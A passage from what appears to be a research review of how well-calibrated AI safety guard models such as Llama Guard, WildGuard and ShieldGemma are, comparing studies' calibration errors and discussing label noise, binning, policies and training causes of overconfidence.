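| Llama Guard | 73.1 | 62.1 | 29.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 99.2 | 63.0 | 21.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8 | 62.9 | 16.4 |

A blank response can't be harmful, so a guard that judged only the response would give "safe" a high probability every time. Instead, the probability of "safe" was 33 to 47 points lower after harmful prompts than after harmless ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the guards behave as if they were still classifying the prompt. However, a blank response is unusual and leaves a guard with only the prompt to judge, so the guards might rely much less on the prompt when there is a real response.

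For each of 250 pairs, Lek and colleagues attached the same real, safe response to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one, then measured how much the guard's verdict on the response changed.

| Guard | Rise in average P(unsafe) after the unsafe prompt | Rise in share of responses flagged (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.386 | 42.4 |
| WildGuard | 0.292 | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.206 | 20.8 |
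| Llama Guard 4 | 0.138 | 13.2 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.122 | 14.0 |
| LLaDA-Guard (the team's own) | 0.099 | 6.0 |
| NemoGuard | 0.019 | 0.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.008 | 0.0 |

The prompt had less influence than in the blank-response test, but its effect was still large for several guards. WildGuard flagged nearly 31 more responses per 100 when only the prompt was changed to an unsafe one. Some of these changes could be reasonable, since an answer that is safe after one question may be unsafe after another. But a guard that relied mainly on the response should have changed its classification much less often.

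Guards still use the response even when the prompt influences their verdicts. Lek and colleagues' version of SafeRLHF includes only prompts that have both a safe and an unsafe response, so the prompt alone gives almost no clue to the right verdict. If half the responses are harmful, flagging all of them would produce an F1 of about 67%. WildGuard's F1 was 92.4% and Qwen3Guard 8B's was 89.7%, so both must have based most of their verdicts on the response.

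This also explains how Qwen3Guard can be the guard most affected by the prompt and still have a lower average ECE on responses than on prompts. The blank-response test and the matched pairs don't measure calibration. If harmful prompts in a dataset usually lead to harmful responses, a guard that takes the prompt into account can give accurate probabilities. The same probabilities would be too high for a chatbot that refuses nearly every harmful request. An operator of such a chatbot should therefore test the guard on refusals to harmful prompts.

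### The role of separate templates

Lek and colleagues attribute the near-zero results of ShieldGemma and NemoGuard to their separate templates for prompts and responses. A template is the fixed text around a conversation that specifies what the guard should judge. ShieldGemma's prompt template includes only the user's message, and its rule covers what "the prompt" must not contain or ask for. The response template includes both the message and the answer, but its rule covers what "the chatbot" must not generate, and its final question is only about the chatbot's response. Google's team also trained ShieldGemma on both tasks, with half of the data for each.

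ShieldGemma's response template still contains the user's message, which could affect the verdict, so Lek and colleagues go too far in saying that separate templates avoid the problem "by construction". ShieldGemma also differs from other guards only in degree, because their templates can specify which turn to judge too. The first Llama Guard's instruction states whether to classify the user's messages or the chatbot's, according to Inan and colleagues. *Granite Guardian* (2024), IBM's paper on its guard, describes a template that marks the chatbot's turn as the primary text and the user's as secondary when the task is to judge a response. Granite Guardian's probability of "unsafe" still rose by 0.122 after an unsafe prompt, so specifying which turn to judge isn't always enough.

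WildGuard has no separate template. It classifies the request before the response, so it has often already labeled the request harmful when it gets to the response. This may be one reason the prompt affects it so strongly.

ShieldGemma's result is weaker evidence for separate templates than NemoGuard's, because a guard that rarely flags responses will rarely change its verdict, whatever the prompt. On SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, the 2B and 27B versions of ShieldGemma had F1 scores below 30%, so they missed most of the harmful responses. The 9B version did better, but Lek and colleagues don't say which size they used in this test. NemoGuard detected harmful responses, with an F1 of 92.4% on SafeRLHF, and the unsafe prompt raised its probability by only 0.019.

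### Removing the prompt

An operator could try to keep the prompt from influencing the verdict by showing the guard only the response. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, using Llama Guard 3 on exchanges in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Removing the prompt reduced Llama Guard 3's false alarms slightly but increased its misses by more. When a harmful prompt had a safe response, the share of cases in which the guard flagged both fell from 4% to 1%. When both were harmful, the share in which it caught the prompt but missed the response rose from 16% to 26%.

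Tasawong and colleagues also report that Llama Guard 3 misclassified more than 99% of exchanges with a safe prompt and a harmful response, often labeling both safe. An innocent prompt could be making the guard miss the harmful response, but the dataset's labels may also explain part of the result. The dataset has a third label, "sensitive", for texts on which the annotators had no clear majority. The team counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. An exchange in which both were sensitive would therefore count as a safe prompt with a harmful response, and a guard that labeled both safe would be marked wrong.

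Sensitive texts are also a useful test of confidence, since a guard should have low confidence on text that divides human annotators. All three models that Tasawong and colleagues examined were overconfident on these texts, often treating them as clearly safe or clearly harmful, whether they were prompts or responses.

### Differences between chatbots

A guard's calibration on responses may also depend on which chatbot wrote them. Liu and colleagues divided the 602 HarmBench responses by chatbot and kept the ten largest groups. The table shows each guard's lowest, highest and mean ECE across the ten groups, and its ECE on all 602 responses.

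| Guard | Lowest ECE (%) | Highest ECE (%) | Mean of ten groups (%) | All responses together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 10.5 (Llama 2) | 49.4 (Solar) | 31.7 | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 5.8 (Qwen) | 39.4 (Zephyr) | 24.8 | 24.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 17.1 (Qwen) | 36.5 (Koala) | 27.8 | 20.8 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.2 (Solar) | 40.8 (Llama 2) | 31.4 | 21.5 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 17.4 (Qwen) | 36.3 (Starling) | 27.6 | 12.1 |
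| WildGuard | 9.2 (Qwen) | 37.3 (Koala) | 19.8 | 13.1 |
| MD-Judge | 14.4 (Qwen) | 26.2 (Koala) | 21.2 | 12.9 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 3.0 (Qwen) | 30.1 (Solar) | 18.6 | 19.8 |
| HarmBench-Llama | 6.4 (Qwen) | 26.7 (Koala) | 20.1 | 27.1 |

The ranges are wide, but each group contains only 33 to 69 responses. If a guard is right 80% of the time, its observed accuracy has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on 33 responses and 9 points on 69. Chance also inflates the ECE of small groups, which is why Hu combined datasets of about 200 items. On 50 responses, even a perfectly calibrated guard could have an ECE of roughly 10%.

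This helps explain why the mean ECE of the ten groups is usually higher than the ECE on all the responses together. The difference is largest for Aegis-Guard-Permissive, with a mean of 27.6% across the groups and an ECE of 12.1% on all the responses. Real differences between chatbots could also contribute. If a guard is overconfident about one chatbot's answers and underconfident about another's, the errors partly cancel out when the answers fall in the same bin.

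One of the published figures for HarmBench-Llama is probably wrong. When each response belongs to exactly one group, the overall ECE can't be higher than the average of the groups' ECEs, weighted by size. The ten groups cover 540 of the 602 responses and have a weighted average ECE of 19.7%. For the overall ECE to reach 27.1%, the guard would need an ECE of about 92% on the other 62 responses, which would mean it was confidently wrong about nearly all of them.

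Some of the differences are still too large to be due to chance. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on 69 responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on 45 from Solar. Its F1 on the Llama 2 responses was only 44.4%, so the low ECE doesn't mean it detected harmful responses well. Harmful answers may have been rare in that group. Aegis-Guard-Defensive, which flags doubtful text, had its highest ECE on the same 69 responses.

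Liu and colleagues suggest that training guards on answers from many chatbots helps them generalize better. Meta trained the first Llama Guard on answers from its own models, and NVIDIA trained the Aegis guards on answers from a Mistral model, while WildGuard and the HarmBench classifiers were trained on answers from a wider range of models. The guards with more varied training data had lower mean ECEs over the ten groups, at 18.6% to 20.1%, compared with 24.8% to 31.7% for the Llama and Aegis guards. But they were not more consistent across chatbots. WildGuard's ECE varied by 28 points, and Llama Guard 3's by 19.

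The team also tested responses from three proprietary chatbots. All nine guards had an ECE of 0.0% on GPT-4's answers, and seven had an ECE below 1% on Claude 2's. Both chatbots had resisted the attacks with clear refusals, which the guards classified correctly and with near certainty. On GPT-3.5's answers, the ECEs ranged from 0.0% for Llama Guard 3 to 39.1% for the first Llama Guard. Liu and colleagues don't say how many responses came from each chatbot.

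## Why do studies of the same guard report different errors?

Studies of the same guards report expected calibration errors (ECEs) of different sizes and disagree about which guard has the lower ECE. For Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, the sizes probably differ because of how one team obtained its confidences. Which guard has the lower ECE varies with the share of harmful text in the datasets each team chose. Policies, labels and small samples also affect the reported errors, especially for guards such as ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard.

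### Two guards on five shared datasets

Liu et al. and Lek et al. both tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on five datasets. The table below shows the share of harmful items, calculated from the counts in the earlier study, and the ECEs.

| Dataset | Harmful items (%) | Llama Guard 3, Liu (%) | Llama Guard 3, Lek (%) | WildGuard, Liu (%) | WildGuard, Lek (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 13 | 14.5 | 7.7 | 19.8 | 8.0 |
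| OpenAI Moderation | 31 | 13.9 | 7.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| XSTest | 44 | 13.9 | 7.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| SafeRLHF | 50 | 25.3 | 7.4 | 23.3 | 6.0 |
| BeaverTails | 55 | 32.3 | 26.6 | 23.2 | 12.7 |
| Mean | | 20.0 | 11.3 | 21.0 | 10.1 |

The earlier study reports a higher ECE in all ten comparisons, and its averages are about twice as high. But in both studies, Llama Guard 3 has the lower ECE on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, and WildGuard has the lower ECE on the other three datasets.

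The SafeRLHF figures aren't comparable, because Liu and colleagues used a random sample, while Lek and colleagues kept only prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe response. Llama Guard 3's F1 was about 71% on the random sample, calculated from its published error rates, and 88.6% on the filtered one. *FanarGuard* (2025), a paper on an Arabic moderation filter, reports 89% for the same guard. The random sample seems to have been much harder, and a guard that makes more mistakes can be more overconfident.

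Llama Guard 3 has almost the same F1 in both studies on the other four datasets, but only the lower ECEs are within the limit that its error rates set on overconfidence. Results from a third team, Han and colleagues, who developed WildGuard, also support the error rates in the earlier study. They tested the first Llama Guard on five of the same prompt datasets, and their F1 scores are within two points of the scores implied by Liu and colleagues' error rates. On SimpleSafetyTests, both are 93.0%.

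If the verdicts and labels are the same, the difference must come from the confidences or the ECE calculation. Different bins are unlikely to be the cause, because the limit holds for any choice of bins.

WildGuard's figures have a similar problem. Lek and colleagues report an F1 of 72.6% on OpenAI Moderation, which has 522 harmful texts among 1,680. WildGuard would have made the most mistakes consistent with that score if it caught all 522 and raised 394 false alarms, so its error rate was at most 23.5%. The same study's ECE of 20.6% is below this limit, but the 33.8% in Liu and colleagues' earlier study is ten points above it. On ToxicChat, the limit is 10.6%, and the ECEs are 8.0% and 19.8% respectively. Liu and colleagues don't publish WildGuard's error rates on these datasets, so their WildGuard may have given different verdicts. If it gave the same ones, ECEs this far above the limit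 mean it must also have been substantially underconfident, which is hard to reconcile with its confidences on WildGuardMix, mostly above 90%.

A small difference in code could have this effect. For example, a program might read the scores of "safe" and "unsafe" one position too early. One word would still score higher, but the scores wouldn't be the probabilities behind the guard's verdict. Nobody has shown that this happened. Until someone reruns the public code, the lower figures are the better estimate for these four datasets.

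### The share of harmful text

The studies rank the guards differently by average ECE. WildGuard has a lower average ECE than Llama Guard 3 in Liu and colleagues' study and in Hu's, but a higher one in Lek and colleagues'.

The reason seems to be that the two guards make opposite kinds of mistakes. In Hu's test, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and flagged 4.8% of harmless ones, while WildGuard missed 10.9% and flagged 13.1%. If *h* is the share of harmful items in a dataset, then

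error rate = *h* × miss rate + (1 − *h*) × false-alarm rate

When half of the items are harmful, as in that test, the error rate is 19.7% for Llama Guard 3 and 12.0% for WildGuard. If 13% were harmful, as in ToxicChat, the same miss and false-alarm rates would give error rates of 8.7% for Llama Guard 3 and 12.8% for WildGuard. The two guards would have equal error rates if about 26% of the items were harmful. Both give most of their verdicts with high confidence, so their ECEs should roughly follow their error rates.

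The published ECEs fit this pattern. Among the eleven main datasets in Liu and colleagues' study, Llama Guard 3 has a lower ECE than WildGuard on the three with the smallest shares of harmful items: ToxicChat (13%), the WildGuardMix responses (17%) and OpenAI Moderation (31%). WildGuard has the lower ECE on the other eight, where at least 44% of the items are harmful. In Lek and colleagues' study, Llama Guard 3 has the lower ECE on ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation and PHTest, a set of harmless prompts. The datasets also differ in other ways and some of the gaps are small, but the harmful share alone correctly predicts which guard has the lower ECE on every dataset where that share is known.

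This effect is strongest on test sets that contain only one class. A guard that flagged everything with complete confidence would have an ECE of 0% on the all-harmful SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench prompts, and 100% on the all-harmless PHTest. WildGuard came close to this when Liu and colleagues applied contextual calibration, which pushed its verdicts towards "unsafe". Its ECE fell to 0.2% on SimpleSafetyTests and 0.1% on the HarmBench prompts but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI Moderation.

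One-class sets can therefore decide which guard comes out ahead. The table recalculates four averages without them.

| Guard and study | Average ECE, all sets (%) | Average ECE without one-class sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive, prompts, Liu | 22.0 | (15.7 + 8.2 + 22.6 + 18.6 + 12.6) / 5 = 15.5 |
| WildGuard, prompts, Liu | 14.4 | (33.8 + 19.8 + 12.0 + 5.0 + 19.7) / 5 = 18.1 |
| Llama Guard 3, Lek | 9.5 | (7.7 + 7.1 + 7.7 + 7.4 + 26.6 + 2.5) / 6 = 9.8 |
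| WildGuard, Lek | 10.9 | (8.0 + 20.6 + 3.3 + 6.0 + 12.7 + 2.1) / 6 = 8.8 |

WildGuard loses its lead to Aegis-Guard-Permissive in the earlier study and overtakes Llama Guard 3 in the later one. Both changes happen because WildGuard flags text readily. This improved its calibration on the two all-harmful sets (ECEs of 4.4% and 6.3%) and worsened it on PHTest (ECE of 23.8%).

A single small dataset can account for much of a guard's average ECE. Aegis-Guard-Permissive's ECE of 59.4% on the 239 HarmBench prompts contributes 8.5 points of its 22.0% average. Datasets with only unsafe or only safe examples are still useful for measuring misses or false alarms, but an ECE averaged over them partly measures how often a guard outputs "unsafe".

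### Similar names, different tests

Some apparent disagreements come from comparing different datasets or models. For example, ToxicChat and Hu's ToxiChat are unrelated datasets, so different results on them don't show whether either study is reliable.

Studies that use the same dataset may select different items from it. Hu, for example, used 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts from the 450 in XSTest. "HarmBench" can refer to the plain requests, to chatbots' responses, or to exchanges that include jailbreak prompts, and a guard's ECE differs greatly among them.

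Studies may also have tested different versions of a guard. On BeaverTails, Pinneri and Louizos report an ECE of 4.7% for Granite Guardian 3.1 2B, while Lek and colleagues report 17.6% for a 2B Granite Guardian. Lek and colleagues call their model version 3.1 in the setup description but version 3.0 in the calibration tables. If they tested 3.0, the two results are for different weights and don't conflict.

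### Policies and templates

A guard can apply its own policy correctly and still be marked wrong when the test set uses a broader one. If the guard confidently passes a text that its policy allows but the dataset labels harmful, the verdict counts as overconfidence in the ECE, even though it would suit an operator who wanted the narrower policy.

The clearest case is ShieldGemma, whose policy covers four harm types, whereas BeaverTails has fourteen categories. ShieldGemma 9B missed 50.2% of the harmful items in Hu's test. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) found that the 2B version missed a similar share, 54.5% of the harmful items in a collection of 79,331 texts.

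But a narrow policy doesn't explain all of those misses. ShieldGemma 2B caught 96% of the texts about suicide and self-harm but only 17% of those labelled harassment, a harm Google trained it to detect. Most of the harassment labels came from an automatic toxicity score rather than people. The score may be based on a different definition of harassment from ShieldGemma's, or ShieldGemma may be bad at detecting this kind of text.

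ShieldGemma's results also depend on how a team combines its policy checks into one verdict. For example, ShieldGemma might give a text a 0.30 probability of violating each of four policies. Taking the highest probability, as Google's team did, produces a "safe" verdict with 0.70 confidence. If the violations were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, and the verdict would be "unsafe". Neither method is generally right, because violations of different policies tend to occur together.

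This may be why studies disagree so widely about ShieldGemma 9B on BeaverTails. Pinneri and Louizos report an ECE of 48.3% and an accuracy of 48%, while Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 21.1% and an F1 of 69%. The same model seems to have classified responses very differently in the two studies. An F1 of 69% requires catching at least half of the harmful responses, but an accuracy of 48% is close to what a guard would get by labeling everything harmless, since about 45% of the items are.

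Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial, so its reported errors also depend on how a study counts the third label, which is for text whose classification could reasonably depend on the context or policy. When Harsh and colleagues counted controversial text as unsafe, the 4B version caught 84.0% of harmful items, and 68.8% of the items it flagged were harmful. When they counted it as safe, the model caught 46.8% of harmful items, but 89.1% of the items it flagged were harmful.

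The choice also affects the probabilities. Suppose Qwen3Guard put 0.3 on "safe", 0.4 on "controversial" and 0.3 on "unsafe". The probability of "unsafe" would be 0.7 in strict mode, which counts controversial text as unsafe, and 0.3 in the looser mode. A researcher who dropped the middle label and rescaled the other two would get 0.5. Lek and colleagues' ECEs for Qwen3Guard are for strict mode only.

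No single Qwen3Guard mode fits every dataset. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) finds that strict mode better matches the labels in the Aegis dataset, which has a stricter policy than others, and that datasets' policies differ more for prompts than for responses. A guard with one fixed policy will therefore be too strict for some prompt datasets and too lenient for others, even if its probabilities are accurate for the policy it learned.

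Researchers can reduce the mismatch by changing the guard's instructions, but they are then testing a different setup. Inan and colleagues added a short description of each dataset's categories to Llama Guard's input when they tested it on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, while Lek and colleagues used each guard's official template. Results obtained with the default policy are more relevant to an operator who keeps that policy.

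*LPG* (2026), which studies guards that check text against a written policy, shows how much the policy text can affect accuracy. Removing the policy lowered accuracy by 12 to 20 points for DynaGuard-8B, a guard built to follow operators' rules, and for Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model tested with and without step-by-step reasoning. Without the policy, all of them classified nearly everything as safe. Another test removed only the rule that a text violated, so that the right verdict became "safe". DynaGuard changed its verdict to "safe" only 36% of the time, compared with 64% for Qwen3-4B without reasoning. A guard may therefore need a policy in its input but still not follow each rule closely.

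Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change a model's judgments, though the evidence comes from general-purpose models. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) had a version of Claude Sonnet judge chatbots' responses under twelve differently worded instructions. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that it judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. In Hu's test, rewording the policy lowered Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on XSTest from 97% to 49%. Fine-tuned guards may be more stable when given their usual template, but nobody has measured how paraphrasing the prompt affects their ECE. Wording is an unlikely cause of the gap between the two main studies, because their F1 scores for Llama Guard 3 agree closely.

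### Training data that overlaps with the test data

A guard may look better on a dataset if its developers trained it on text from the same source. Even if the training and test data share no items, the guard has learned what that dataset's annotators count as harmful.

The two Aegis guards offer a rough test, because NVIDIA made them by training the first Llama Guard further on its Aegis data. In Liu and colleagues' study, ECE on the Aegis test prompts was 29.6% for the original Llama Guard, 16.4% for the defensive Aegis version and 22.6% for the permissive one.

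| Guard | Reduction in ECE on Aegis (points) | Average reduction on the other six prompt sets (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 13.2 | 4.6 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 7.0 | 6.5 |

The defensive version improved much more on its home dataset than elsewhere, while the permissive version improved about equally on both. Even the defensive version's larger gain may not come from training on similar data, because that version treats doubtful text as unsafe, which helps on a dataset where 65% of the prompts are harmful.

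WildGuard was not clearly better calibrated on its own dataset, WildGuardMix. Its ECE on the WildGuardMix prompts was 19.7%, higher than its 14.4% average and than either Aegis guard's ECE. Hu also found that the results changed little after excluding pairs of guard and dataset with known overlap.

Undocumented overlap between training and test data is harder to rule out. Lek and colleagues point out that some guards' training sets are not public. Outsiders can't check whether these guards were trained on a test set, and public datasets such as BeaverTails are obvious candidates for training data.

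### Wrong and disputed labels

A test set with wrong labels can make a well-calibrated guard look overconfident. Suppose that a guard gives verdicts with confidence *c* and that a share *c* of them are truly right. If a share *e* of the labels are wrong at random, a verdict matches its label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = *c*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *c*)*e* = *c* − *e*(2*c* − 1)

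The guard therefore appears overconfident by *e*(2*c* − 1). With 10% of the labels wrong, this false overconfidence is 2 points at a confidence of 0.60, 6 points at 0.80 and 9.8 points at 0.99. Label errors distort measured calibration most for guards with saturated scores, whose confidences are nearly all close to 1. They can also hide underconfidence. With the same 10% of labels wrong, a guard that is always right but has a confidence of 0.90 would look perfectly calibrated.

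Random label errors alone can't explain the largest ECEs. Llama Guard 3 has an ECE of 26.6% on BeaverTails. For a calibrated guard with near-certain verdicts to have an ECE that high, more than a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong.

Agreement between annotators is some evidence of label quality. For the WildGuardMix test set, Han and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.55 for whether the prompt was harmful, 0.72 for whether the response was a refusal, and 0.50 for whether the response was harmful. Since 44% of the prompts were harmful, a kappa of 0.55 means that two annotators agreed on roughly 78% of all prompts.

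The final labels should be more accurate than any one annotator's. If three annotators voted and made mistakes independently, that level of agreement would imply that each was wrong about 13% of the time and the majority about 4%. Label errors would then create a false gap of about four points for a near-certain guard, a small part of the 20.5% ECE reported for Llama Guard 3 on these prompts. The team also used GPT-4 to find suspicious labels and checked them by hand, which probably removed some errors. But annotators tend to be wrong about the same difficult texts, so a majority vote corrects fewer mistakes than it would if their errors were independent.

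ToxicChat has a similar safeguard. According to Inan and colleagues, at least three annotators had to agree on whether a message was toxic.

Hu checked labels another way, by asking GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to relabel 25 items from each of six datasets without seeing the original labels. Over all 150 items, the models' agreement with the original labels was high, with Cohen's kappa (the version for two raters) at 0.89 and 0.87 respectively. On Aegis, kappa was only 0.68 and 0.61, equivalent to disagreeing with about four and five of the 25 labels.

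The two models agreed with each other much more often on the Aegis items (kappa 0.91), so they mostly rejected the same labels. This suggests that the Aegis labels follow a different policy rather than contain many random errors. That would also fit the results for Llama Guard 3, which missed 43.3% of the harmful Aegis prompts but flagged only 2.4% of the harmless ones. Many of those misses might be correct under a more lenient policy.

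For BeaverTails, the same check gave kappas of 0.92 and 0.84, or about one and two disagreements in 25 items. That is reassuring, but the sample is too small to be conclusive. Even if only one of the 25 labels is wrong, the true share of wrong labels could be as high as 20%.

Harsh and colleagues show that the definition of "harmful" can strongly affect how overconfident a guard appears. Most of their texts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset with automatic toxicity scores from 0 to 1, and they had to choose the score above which a text counted as unsafe. Raising that cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the unsafe share of the whole collection from 90.6% to 24.5%, and the share of Qwen3Guard's "unsafe" verdicts that were right fell from 96.5% to 33.8%.

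The guard's verdicts and probabilities were the same throughout. If its average confidence in the "unsafe" verdicts had been 0.95, it would have gone from slightly underconfident to 61 points overconfident. Few datasets let researchers vary the definition so freely, but every dataset has a line between safe and unsafe, and its position can change the measured ECE far more than random labeling mistakes can.

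### Bins and small samples

The ECE depends on the number of bins. With too few, errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a bin. With too many, each bin holds few verdicts, and chance differences between confidence and accuracy add to the ECE.

*Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) warns that using too few bins can make the ECE too low, particularly when most confidences fall into one or two of them. Guard confidences usually cluster this way. Liu and colleagues' highest bin runs from 0.933 to 1. Suppose a guard gives 500 verdicts at 0.940 confidence, of which 99.0% are right, and 500 at 0.999, of which 94.9% are right. It is underconfident by 5 points in the first group and overconfident by 5 in the second. Both groups fall into the same bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 96.95%, so the measured ECE is zero.

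Equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of verdicts, divide this crowded range more finely. Hu calculated the ECE of six general-purpose models with both ten equal-width bins and ten equal-mass bins, using about 1,400 items per model. The two results differed by at most 0.3 points. Guards might show larger differences, but this finding makes it less likely that the type of bin explains gaps of six points or more.

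Small samples usually push the ECE up. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with confidences like those of a real image classifier. With 200 items and 15 equal-width bins, the estimated calibration error was consistently large, although the true error was zero. Their measure squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging, so its values aren't directly comparable with the guards' ECEs, but small samples inflate both for the same reason.

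The bias is worst for well-calibrated models and can reverse for poorly calibrated ones. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins give more accurate estimates than equal-width bins and that the best number of bins grows with the sample. They propose using the largest number of equal-mass bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives bounds on the bias for both types of bin and uses them to find the best number of bins.

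For guards, the upward bias matters mainly when the measured ECE is low and the dataset is small. On the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, a perfectly calibrated guard would have a measured ECE of about 1.4% if all its confidences were near 0.97, and about 7% if they were spread evenly over five bins between 0.5 and 1. WildGuard's 4.4% on this dataset could therefore be partly or entirely due to chance, but Llama Guard's 32.6% is too large to be explained that way.

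How a team combines datasets can affect the reported error more than the number of bins does. Hu reports two ECEs for each general-purpose model, one for all the items pooled together and one averaged over the separate datasets. For five of the six models, the average was at most half a point higher. For OLMo-2-7B, it was 17.2%, compared with 12.7% for the pooled items. The model's ECE was 44.6% on BeaverTails and 3.9% on Aegis. Pooling allowed overconfidence on some datasets to cancel underconfidence on others. The main guard results in all three studies are averages over datasets, so the choice between pooling and averaging doesn't explain their disagreements, but comparing one of those averages with a pooled figure would be misleading.

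None of the three studies gives confidence intervals for the guards' ECEs. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) provides a method for computing intervals, with mathematical guarantees for large samples, but it applies to the version of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

When a guard's verdicts are near-certain, its ECE is close to its error rate, so we can still estimate a rough margin for the ECE from the error rate. If the guard is wrong 15% of the time, the 95% margin is about five points either way on 200 items, three points on the 450 prompts in XSTest and 1.6 points on 2,000 items. These margins only cover how the result might change with a new sample of similar text, so they can't explain why two teams got different ECEs for the same guard on the same items.

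## What makes guard models miscalibrated?

The best-supported explanation is that guards learn from all-or-nothing labels, so training can keep pushing their probabilities towards 0 and 1 even after their verdicts are right. Experiments on image classifiers and general language models support this, but nobody has isolated the effect in a guard. Reducing annotators' disagreement to a single label may make the problem worse, but this is untested. Another suspected cause is that guards react too strongly to single words and phrases. Researchers have observed this in released guards, but haven't shown that it causes the calibration errors.

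### How training rewards extreme probabilities

Developers train a guard by adjusting its weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the NLL on the training data. The loss for each verdict is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the guard gives to the labelled verdict. The target for *q* is always 100%. Inan and colleagues, for example, had their red team mark each prompt and response as either safe or unsafe.

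If *d* is the guard's score for the labelled verdict minus its score for the other verdict, then *q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)). A small increase in *d* lowers the loss by about 1 − *q* times that increase, so 1 − *q* measures how strongly training pushes *d* up.

| Lead (*d*) | Probability of the labelled verdict (*q*) | Loss | Push (1 − *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.10 |
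| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The verdict is right as soon as the lead is above zero, but the loss keeps falling as the lead grows. Training therefore keeps pushing the lead higher, with a force that weakens but never reaches zero. If a guard already classified every training text correctly, doubling all its leads would lower the loss on every text without changing any verdict.

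The training loss also penalizes confident mistakes, which discourages extreme probabilities. Suppose a guard can't distinguish between ten training texts, so it gives them all the same probability of being unsafe, and nine are labeled "unsafe" and one "safe". Raising that probability from 0.90 to 0.99 would lower the total loss on the nine by 0.86 but raise the loss on the tenth by 2.30. The total loss is lowest at 0.90, the share labeled "unsafe". All-or-nothing labels are therefore not enough to cause overconfidence.

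The balance no longer holds if the model is large enough to tell the ten texts apart by incidental details. It can then memorize the exception, classify all ten correctly and push every probability towards 0 or 1. If nine in ten new texts of the same kind are harmful, a guard that flags them all with 0.99 confidence is overconfident by nine percentage points.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar pattern in a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 categories. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities became less accurate, as measured by NLL. Deeper and wider networks also had higher ECEs, as did networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The team doesn't claim that these features caused the miscalibration.

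It is unclear how far this applies to guards. The image network went through its training data hundreds of times, so it could easily have memorized the images. Meta trained the first Llama Guard for only 500 steps, or about one pass through the data.

Llama Guard could instead be overconfident because the test texts differ from its training texts. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that cross-entropy training gives a language model well-calibrated probabilities when the training data represent the task. A guard might therefore be well calibrated on text similar to its developers' data and overconfident on other text. The evidence is mixed. HarmBench-Llama was much better calibrated on data related to its developers' own than on WildGuardMix, but WildGuard was no better calibrated on its own dataset than on others.

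### Evidence from other language models

*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about labels. It compares open language models with and without instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned models were visibly more overconfident on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

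The team then fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with and without label smoothing, which moves a small part of the target to the other options. With two verdicts, for example, a target of 95% instead of 100% would make the loss lowest at a lead of 2.9, and any larger lead would raise it. Smoothing reduced calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy, although it helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model much more than the smaller ones. This is good evidence that all-or-nothing targets contribute to overconfidence, but the models were answering exam questions, not judging whether text was harmful.

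*Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) studies a task closer to a guard model's, in which the model answers a multiple-choice question with one letter. Fine-tuning four models on all-or-nothing labels barely reduced their overconfidence in wrong answers, and sometimes increased it. But the untuned models had example questions in their prompts and the tuned ones didn't, so the training wasn't the only difference.

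*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) also finds that confidence scores based on token probabilities are more prone to overconfidence after fine-tuning. A model's confidence in an output often changed while the output's quality stayed the same. This may be because text that resembles the training data can get a high probability whether or not it is good.

WildGuard was better calibrated than the general-purpose Mistral-7B in Hu's test, so fine-tuning for moderation doesn't always make calibration worse. Training on safety labels may improve a model's probabilities overall but still leave them too extreme.

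### What a single label leaves out

A majority-vote label doesn't record how close the vote was. A text that two of three annotators call unsafe gets the same label as one that all three call unsafe. Training on the majority label gives both texts a target of 100%, whereas training on the vote shares would give them targets of 67% and 100%.

Split votes seem to be common. The agreement scores that Rao and colleagues report for the WildGuardMix test set imply that its three annotators disagreed on about a third of the prompts and a fifth of the responses, leaving aside answers of "unsure". Similar disagreement in a training set would disappear from its labels in the same way.

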